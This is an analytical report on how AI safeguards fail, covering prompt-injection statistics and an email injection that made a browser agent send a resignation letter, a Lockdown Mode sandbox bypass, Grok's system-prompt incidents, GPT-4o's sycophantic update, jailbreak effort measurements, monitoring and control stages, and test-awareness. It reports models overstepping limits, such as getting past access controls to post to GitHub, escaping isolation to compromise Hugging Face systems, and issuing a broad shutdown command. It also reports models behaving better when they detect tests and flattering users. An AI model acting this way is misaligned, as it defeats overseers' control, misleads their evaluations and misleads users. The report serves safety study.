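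Models also resisted dangerous instructions in tool text more reliably than trivial ones. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but kept to the expected language only 45.9% of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because they resisted instructions to misreport what a document said just 45.4% of the time, and a false summary can do harm if someone relies on it.

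These scores come from messages written in advance, but real attackers adapt. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, the model scored 44% before retraining and 100% after. They then paid 127 people to attack models on the training tasks, offered a bounty for success, and let them keep refining their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the 11.7% to 7.1%.

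Usually 17 people attacked the same combination of model and task. The formula for repeated tries gives an 88% chance that at least one of them would beat the retrained model. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, but a safeguard that stops most attackers may still fail when many people try.

The hierarchy may also have too few levels for agents, which read text from many sources that deserve different amounts of trust. An office assistant might have to rank a manager's email above a colleague's, and a colleague's above a stranger's. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five levels and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more.

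### Can developers solve prompt injection?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated tester found against its browser agent. The tester planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks, but it wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C also thinks developers may never eliminate it.

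OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is more hopeful, predicting that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person does. That seems plausible, and Claude's perfect score in one column of the table fits it. But people often fall for scams, so doing better than a person is a much lower standard than the guarantee a database can offer. Attackers can also send instructions in bulk, so even a very low success rate could be enough for them.

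Filters that scan incoming text don't solve the problem either. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary business messages. It says that recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and that filters often lack the context they need. In testing, a 2025 attack of this kind on ChatGPT worked half the time.

OpenAI and David C therefore recommend limiting what a deceived model can do. An attack needs a way to influence the model and an action that causes harm, such as sending data to a stranger. The developer can restrict the action with ordinary software, much as a shop's computer system caps the refunds a clerk can approve. David C quotes a simple version of the principle, which is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger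 could use. This protects the user well but rules out much of what people want an assistant to do with their email.

#### The bypass of Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applied the same idea in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people at high risk of attack. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business customers on 13 February, and personal accounts followed on 4 June. The setting switches off live web access, agent mode, file downloads and other features through which a manipulated model could send data out. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so a cleverly worded message can't override them. Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of an attack, when the data leaves. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison (2026), it does not keep malicious instructions from reaching the model. Willison also points out the implication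 that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attacker.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a working web page inside a chat, in a sealed-off area called a sandbox. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that pop-up windows from this page could escape both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode's restrictions. An attacker could have used this to copy a user's conversation or display a fake software update. In the web version, the user first had to click on the page, but in an older desktop program the window could open by itself (InternetUA, *У ChatGPT знайшли спосіб обходити захист і викрадати історію листування*, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details became public in early November.

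The bypass exploited a flaw in the software around the model and did not depend on the model misjudging an instruction. Until OpenAI fixed the flaw, Lockdown Mode gave no protection along that route, which made the failure worse than a failure of training. It was also easier to repair, because no rewording of the attack could get through that route after the fix, whereas training only makes each attack less likely to work. Other routes may remain. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning about "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", which describes the flaw well.

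This failure is hard to classify because OpenAI added the preview and introduced Lockdown Mode in the same month, February 2026. If the preview came second, the cause was a developer change that weakened an existing safeguard. If the preview came first, Lockdown Mode had a gap from the start.

### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

A model that always obeyed its system prompt would still fail whenever the prompt was wrong. Better training on the instruction hierarchy makes a bad prompt more dangerous, because the model follows it more faithfully.

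In May 2025 Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of "white genocide". Grok's developer, then called xAI, blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The behaviour stopped within a few hours of attracting attention.

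An employee had made the change, and it had somehow skipped the normal code review, BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports. xAI promised tighter controls on edits, began publishing Grok's system prompts and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It had already had a warning in February, when an unapproved edit made Grok ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). A co-founder blamed that edit on an employee too.

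Two months later, on 8 July, the new controls failed to prevent a worse incident, in which Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update the night before, which had restored old instructions that should no longer have been in use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that these instructions made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. Ticong (2025), in *Grok's Meltdown*, puts the duration at 16 hours.

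To find the cause, xAI tried removing parts of the instructions, a version of the first check described earlier. It identified three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One encouraged Grok to be blunt without fear of offending people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of these mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. The harm came from combining them with extremist posts. The instruction to reflect a post's tone is especially risky because it lets outside text influence the model in a way the instruction hierarchy is supposed to prevent.

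xAI's account may be incomplete. Fortune (2025) reports that on 7 July the company had also deliberately edited Grok's system prompt, telling it to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. That edit resembles the old instructions closely enough that it could have contributed. xAI's experiments count against this, but outsiders would need the full set of instructions that Grok received that day to repeat them.

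According to Maginative (2025), xAI removed the old code and restructured the system. Willison (2025) reports that within days the company found two more faults in its new model, Grok 4. The model searched the web when asked for its surname, found jokes about the earlier incident and called itself MechaHitler. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI fixed both faults by editing the prompt again.

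### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's failure came from training. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This counts as a safeguard failure, even though nobody was asking for anything prohibited, because OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

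During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

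A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

(1 − *w*) × (primary score) + *w* × (user approval),

where *w* is the weight on approval. An honest answer has a primary score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If two changes each add 0.2 to the weight, either one alone leaves the model honest, but together they reward flattery.

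OpenAI tested the combined model, and the offline results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

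The users' approval was weak evidence because it partly repeated the mistake in training. If a model has learned from ratings to please people, a trial that measures whether people are pleased will show success and miss the same problem.

OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, including those identified from testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.

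### Are these failures easier to prevent?

In one respect they are, because the developer controls the change that causes the failure, usually still has the earlier version, and faces no attacker looking for a way around the repair. But some of the incidents would have been harder to catch than others.

| Incident | Time in use | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Hours | A second person's approval for every prompt edit |
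| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Tests of the complete instructions, using hostile posts |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 4 to 5 days | A test for flattery with the power to stop a release |
| ChatGPT's preview, 2026 | Up to 7 months | A search for routes out of Lockdown Mode in every feature |

The May incident was the easiest to prevent. Software companies routinely stop one person from changing a live product alone, and xAI's review process should have done so. Preventing the July incident would have taken more than reviewing the intended prompt, because other code added old instructions that were not in it. Testers would also have needed to include the kind of post that provoked the worst answers.

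The GPT-4o failure was harder to catch because someone first had to think to measure flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems, but it had not yet made their work part of its release process. The fix also conflicts with the commercial aim of pleasing users. When Guo and colleagues made GPT-5-Mini better at following the instruction hierarchy, its score on a measure of user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A company that approved updates mainly by popularity might have rejected that safer model and released the flattering GPT-4o update.

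Releasing a change to a small share of users first can reveal rare faults that testers miss. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 500 conversations will miss it 61% of the time (0.999^500), while a trial with 100,000 conversations will produce about 100 examples. However, the trial helps only if someone looks for the fault in those conversations. OpenAI ran such a trial for GPT-4o and interpreted users' approval as a good sign.

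How long a fault stays in a deployed product also depends on how visible it is. Grok's answers were public and outrageous, and millions of people could notice GPT-4o's flattery, but nobody would notice the hole in Lockdown Mode by using ChatGPT normally. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a similar flaw, a route to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. The Hacker News reports that in October another company disclosed a second flaw in the preview, which let an attacker take over a user's account through a shared chat. As developers connect models to more features, these hard-to-notice failures will probably become more common, and outside researchers may often find them before the developer does.

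In the 2025 cases, undoing the change fixed the problem quickly, but preventing another failure was harder. After the February edit, xAI needed a rule that nobody could change the prompt alone, yet in May an employee still could. Its May repairs concentrated on prompt edits, and the July fault came through other code. OpenAI's new tests should catch another sycophantic update, but a fault that nobody has thought to measure could get through in the same way. Its promise to take testers' unease seriously may therefore help more than the new tests, if the company keeps it when a popular update is ready for release.

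## How do gains in capability defeat safeguards that used to hold?

Some safeguards become inadequate without being changed, because the model has become more capable. This happens in four ways. A new skill can open a weakness that earlier models did not have. A model can keep trying where earlier models gave up. A safeguard's failures can have worse results even if they are no more frequent. And a model that recognises safety tests can behave better in them than in real use, which leads its developer to overrate the safeguards.

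### Skills that outgrow a safeguard

In 2024 Anthropic reported that longer context windows, which let a model read much more text at once, had enabled a new kind of jailbreak that relies on a very long prompt. This fits Wei and colleagues' prediction that safety training would need to cover more as models gained skills.

Gains in capability can defeat a classifier that is weaker than the model it protects. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system may be easier to attack if the user and the model can converse in a language or encoding that the classifier does not understand. Suppose a model understands 60 languages and its classifier understands 50 of them. If the next model understands 100 and the classifier stays the same, the number of unprotected languages rises from 10 to 50. The classifier's own tests would not reveal the problem, because its scores on them would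 not change.

The institute describes this as a possibility rather than something that has happened. The best evidence that it is realistic comes from Wei and colleagues' test of refusals, in which GPT-4 answered far more encoded requests than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A developer can use a stronger classifier, but it takes more computation for every message. The developer can also block any message the classifier can't process, but this shuts out honest users who write in less common languages. A linear probe, which takes the main model's internal activations as input, could benefit from that model's capabilities, but engineers would still have to test the probe in each new language.

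### A model that keeps trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company began internal use of a model it had built that year to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored access, which let it find problems before more people used the model.

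Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The newer model often kept trying and sometimes got around it. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour getting past the limits on outside access and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new method and used it in their own entries.

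The model also wrongly gave text from a contest page priority over the user's instruction. But earlier models that tried to make the submission did no harm, because the restrictions stopped them.

Persistence alone can make a model much more likely to get past the same restriction. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a model that makes three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that makes 300 succeeds about 95% of the time. The new model may also have been more skilled at each attempt. OpenAI could check this by limiting it to as many attempts as the earlier models made.

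#### The repair

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. Its existing tests had missed them, partly because those tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. The company says that when a model improved on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in use. This is a useful check because a model could learn from such tests to avoid only the past incidents they were built from.

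It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, much as chatbots follow their system prompts less closely in long conversations with people. Training the model to remember the instructions kept it compliant for longer. But forgetting can't explain every case, because the model sometimes explicitly wrote that it was bypassing a control.

The third change was to monitor whole sessions, because a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The new monitor follows the session as it develops and can pause it, after which the user reviews the model's actions and decides whether it may continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

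To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model connected to other computers on the internal network without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

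OpenAI gave no detection rate, and it acknowledged that the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay. All the replayed tasks had led to misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about, so the replay is fair evidence that the repair works on familiar failures but weaker evidence that it works on new ones. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

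Long sessions also give a monitor more chances to be wrong. If it checks a session 2,000 times and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 86% of harmless sessions will have at least one needless pause (1 − 0.999^2000). OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. False alarms are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because users who see many of them may stop looking carefully before they let the model continue.

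The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the failures in detail, but argued that the repair mostly treated symptoms. On this view, a model that will break its instructions to finish a task is still misaligned after a monitor starts catching it. The objection seems right about monitoring, which catches violations without changing what the model tries to do. It is less fair to the training in remembering instructions, which did change the model's behaviour. The next model may be even more persistent, so it matters whether the monitoring or the training contributed more to the repair, and OpenAI's account does not separate their effects.

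### The same lapse with worse results

A safeguard can keep exactly the same failure rate and still become inadequate. The expected harm from misuse is roughly

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success.

If a developer halves the chance that an attack succeeds while the harm from each success grows tenfold, the expected harm is five times as high. The developer would still report an improvement if it reported only the attack success rate.

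There is some evidence that safeguard failures have become more harmful. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for a virus experiment. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet. If 10% of people would succeed with the internet alone, about 34% would succeed with a model. When safeguards failed on models that lacked this ability, users could get little help of this kind.

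Gains in capability can also defeat restrictions on what a model can reach. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of the company's research systems and some systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so this was a failure of containment during a test, not of the safeguards on a released product.

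An agent that leaves its permitted area can do serious damage if it is able to break into another company's systems, rather than just cause embarrassment by entering a contest. The agents' tasks explain some of this difference, since one was training a small model and the others were practising attacks. But a much weaker model on the same hacking test would probably have found no way into Hugging Face, however poor the isolation.

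*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI on 18 August, gives two reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The second reason doesn't involve a failure. US officials had reasoned similarly about Fable 5 in June.

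### Models that recognise tests

Developers usually test a safeguard to decide whether it is good enough. These tests become less reliable if the model can tell them from real use, because it may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of behaving as it normally would. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses this problem under the name "eval-awareness". AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

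An invented example shows how far tests could underestimate a model's failure rate. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it classifies a task as a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, it will break the rule in 1.9% of them. If it misclassifies 5% of real tasks as tests, it will break the rule in about 9.6% of them. A developer relying on the tests would underestimate the failure rate on real tasks by a factor of about five.

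Models seem to recognise tests more often than they used to. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being tested 1% to 2% of the time and experimental OpenAI models 20.6% of the time. These were different models in different tests, so the figures do not measure growth precisely. OpenAI has better evidence because it followed models through training. It found that o3 and later models reasoned more about the test itself during capability training.

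Other developers' models show the same trend. The Information reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. Neo Research, the laboratory behind this finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

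Most of these measurements count what models write while reasoning. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rates may be higher. For the same reason, training a model to stop mentioning tests might only hide the problem, as Hobbhahn warns.

#### Do they behave better in tests?

A model's recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do, and the real-use cases involved similar decisions. All six models behaved worse in the tests.

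Hsu and Arnesen found that a model's belief about what a test measured affected its results more than knowing that it was being tested. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures determination might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

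The result is reassuring about those six models but not about more capable ones. If wrong guesses made the six look worse than they were, correct guesses will make a model look better than it is, and models tend to guess better as they become more capable.

A small experiment from the following week fits this prediction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time, and 53% of the time when an added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. This does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence revealed that the test was about behaviour as well as that it was a test.

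In peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw that was not a deliberate trap. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single task. Still, anyone choosing between the two models by benchmark score could have overestimated the difference in honesty.

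One remedy is to make tests resemble real use, and OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation to do this. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and simulated traffic 5.1% of the time, but almost always recognised standard tests such as SWE-Bench. This is good evidence that the model cannot easily tell the simulation from real use. It is less clear whether the simulation predicts the model's behaviour, because it had mixed results against a simple baseline taken from the previous model's behaviour in real use. Rare and extreme situations are also hard to simulate, since ordinary traffic contains few of them.

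### Does capability predict robustness?

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks, which suggests that capability gains don't only weaken safeguards. It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and robustness by how often attacks succeeded, averaged over several kinds of malicious request. The attacks came from a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI.

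The result was *R*² = 0.097. To calculate *R*², researchers draw the straight line that best predicts robustness from capability, and compare its errors with those from simply guessing the average every time:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) ÷ (sum of squared errors from the average).

An R² of 1 would mean that capability predicts robustness perfectly, and an R² of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict robustness at all. At 0.097, the typical prediction error is only about 5% smaller than it would be if one ignored capability (1 − √0.903). A buyer can therefore infer very little from a model's science score about how well it resists attack.

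The figure does not show that capability has no effect. Suppose one company makes more capable models with poor safeguards and another makes less capable models with good ones. Within each company, the more capable models might be harder to attack, but the difference between the companies could hide this in the combined data. Capability could also make models more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others, so that the effects cancel out.

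Chance could also have affected the result, because there are few leading models to compare. The size of the correlation is the square root of *R*², or about 0.31. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.31 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.66. The result is good evidence against the claim that robustness comes automatically with capability, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

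The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. A comparison within one model supports this more directly than the correlation does. Testers needed much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other subjects on the same model. The model's general capability was the same, so the difference had to come from something else, such as extra classifiers for biology.

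### Capability as a defence

A company's work on safeguards may also achieve more with a more capable model. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples to become robust when trained against attacks. A stronger model can follow more complicated rules, recognize disguised requests that would fool a weaker one, and serve as a better monitor.

Deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in December 2024 with its reasoning models, makes direct use of this. Ordinary safety training shows a model many examples of good answers and leaves it to work out the rules behind them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules themselves and has it reason over them before it answers. It works roughly like this:

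1. OpenAI writes detailed rules for each kind of sensitive request.
2. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules, reasons about how they apply and writes an answer.
3. A second model, which can also see the rules, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the best.
4. OpenAI trains the new model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers, but leaves out the rules. The model has to learn to recall them by itself.
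5. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules.

A model's ability to decode unfamiliar requests creates the weakness called mismatched generalization. The method addresses this weakness because a model that decodes such a request while reasoning can compare its meaning with a rule.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, which is more impressive than improving on either alone. But o1 was also better at reasoning in general, so the comparison does not show how much the rules contributed. The UK AI Security Institute names deliberative alignment among the measures behind recent progress against biological misuse. Companies also added new classifiers and repaired jailbreaks faster in the same period, so the contribution of deliberative alignment is hard to isolate.

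Reasoning over rules can't give a model facts it lacks, so it may do little against users who lie about their purpose or split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The rules' effect is also stored in the model's weights, and there is no particular reason to expect it to survive fine-tuning better than ordinary refusals do.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to measure how well a safeguard works. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research used a version of the method to train o3 against covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But some of the training described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* at least doubled how often the model recognised a test. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed that awareness and decreased when they added it. Part of the fall to 0.4% may therefore have come from the model getting better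 at noticing tests, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

### What OpenAI changed in November 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI no longer relied only on a model's good behaviour during development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, matches safeguards to the stage a model has reached. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages as follows.

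| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Safety training, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Safety training, classifiers and later investigation |

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The most capable models now train without internet access. OpenAI monitors all their output during research and internal deployment, and uses teams of its strongest models to search continually for ways out of the isolation.

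The company says it is strictest during research because the models have not finished their safety training, nobody reviews each of their many actions, and they work in larger groups than customers use. In one case, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, or if the system itself breaks down. The decision can take much longer. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. The company has since made the stop automatic when monitoring detects internet access. A person will presumably still have to judge subtler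 misbehaviour.

These changes depend on monitoring keeping up with the models. OpenAI tests how easy each model is to monitor, and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. This works as long as models keep writing out such intentions. Using existing models to look for ways out has a similar limit, because a new model may find one they missed, as the long-running model did when it got past restrictions that had stopped its predecessors.

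The plan also relies more on safety training as a model reaches more people. This is hard to avoid, since a model in ordinary use can't be cut off from the world. But it means that the decision to move a model out of isolation depends on tests of its behaviour, which a capable model may recognise as tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges a related problem. The company would like to justify each training run with a structured safety argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but says that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes such arguments hard to construct for AI.

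Outsiders have started to examine some of these assumptions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Three days later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will look for models' attempts to undermine their own safety controls, in both internal use and tests, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

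## Which failures return with each generation, and what does that predict?

Before releasing a new model, a developer needs to know which old failures to expect again. The table gives one case of each of the five failure classes in each of four periods, or a dash where no case from earlier sections fits. "Lab" marks a controlled study or a developer's own test.

| Class | To 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
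|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Bing misbehaves in long chats (February 2023) | Chatbots stop following system prompts within eight rounds (lab) | OpenAI admits that safeguards weaken in long chats (August) | Models leave their trained character in emotional chats (lab) |
| Fine-tuning | Ten examples undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals (lab, 2023) | Llama 3 loses its refusals in minutes (lab) | Training on insecure code causes broad misbehaviour (lab) | Hugging Face hosts over 6,500 models with safeguards removed (July) |
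| Disguised request | Jailbreaks defeat GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 (lab, 2023) | Extended questioning gets biological guidance from ChatGPT (lab) | Hackers use Claude against about 30 organisations (September) | GAO gets attack plans from four chatbots (spring) |
| Capability gain | GPT-4 answers encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read (lab, 2023) | Longer context windows allow a new kind of jailbreak (lab) | — | OpenAI's long-running model gets around restrictions (by July) |
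| Developer change | — | — | An unauthorised edit changes Grok's answers (May) | A new ChatGPT feature leaves a hole in Lockdown Mode (February to September) |

Three of the 20 cells are empty. Whether the 2025 cell is empty depends on how one sorts the cases, because Claude did most of the work in that year's hacking campaign, and a much weaker model probably could not have. The early cells under developer change may be empty because records are missing, since outsiders can rarely identify a bad edit unless the company explains it. The 2026 case in that row is doubtful, because the feature may predate Lockdown Mode.

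One case a year is enough to fill a cell in this table, so a class of failure that had become ten times rarer could look the same as one that had not improved.

### A technique can disappear while its class returns

Developers can often block a particular technique, but the weakness behind it may remain and allow another. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked two leading systems released six months apart, a publicly known jailbreak worked on the first, but the institute needed a new one for the second. Similarly, GAO's investigators found in 2026 that prompts from published research failed but improvised ones succeeded.

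Every system can keep failing while attacks become much harder to develop. Suppose three techniques work against a model, and an expert needs 10 minutes to develop the first, an hour for the second and seven hours for the third. If the developer blocks the first two, the easiest remaining attack takes seven hours to develop instead of 10 minutes, but a tester who records only whether some attack works will see no change.

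Fine-tuning still breaks the safeguards of newer models. In 2023, ten examples were enough to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Dmitrii Volkov's *Badllama 3* described removing Llama 3's refusals in minutes, and in 2026 the methods in *TamperBench* still worked on all 21 open-weight models tested. Attackers haven't needed a fundamentally new method, because a developer can't patch weights that other people hold.

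Failures caused by developer changes usually don't return in the same form. The company undoes the faulty edit, and the next failure comes from a different kind of change. Grok is a partial exception, because unapproved edits to its system prompt caused problems in both February and May 2025, though the July failure came from other code.

Distribution shift returns when people start using models in new ways. Microsoft did not expect two-hour chats with Bing in 2023. By 2025 many people were discussing personal troubles with ChatGPT at length, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents retained their instructions less well during long runs. Long sessions contributed to the problem each time, but each fix mainly addressed the use that had just failed.

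### How much harder attacks have become

The UK AI Security Institute has the best public measurements of attackers' effort. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, and by December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested this way. The institute reports that a system jailbroken this way provides prohibited information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

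The institute does not say how many systems this covers. If it tested ten and broke them all, and the next system is similar, the institute's chance of breaking it too is probably at least 74%, because a lower chance would produce ten successes in a row less than 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). With 30 systems, the chance would probably be at least 90%.

The effort varies much more than the outcome. In the two tests six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply the known jailbreak and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop the new one. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily.

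Two searches are very little data. Suppose that search times follow an exponential distribution, like waiting times for a random event. If two models are equally robust, the second search will take at least 40 times as long as the first in only one pair out of 41 (1 ÷ (1 + 40)). The second system was therefore probably harder to break. But the same assumption gives a 95% range for the true ratio from about 1 to about 1,600, so the figure of 40 is very rough. The institute also doesn't explain how it chose this pair, and the more tests it ran, the easier it would be to find a pair with such a large difference.

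In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gives further comparisons and calls time "a pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different subjects | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

According to the summary of the talk, open-weight models were also 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Progress therefore looks rapid or slight depending on the measure. The same companies protected other subjects much less well than the seven-hour attack alone would suggest.

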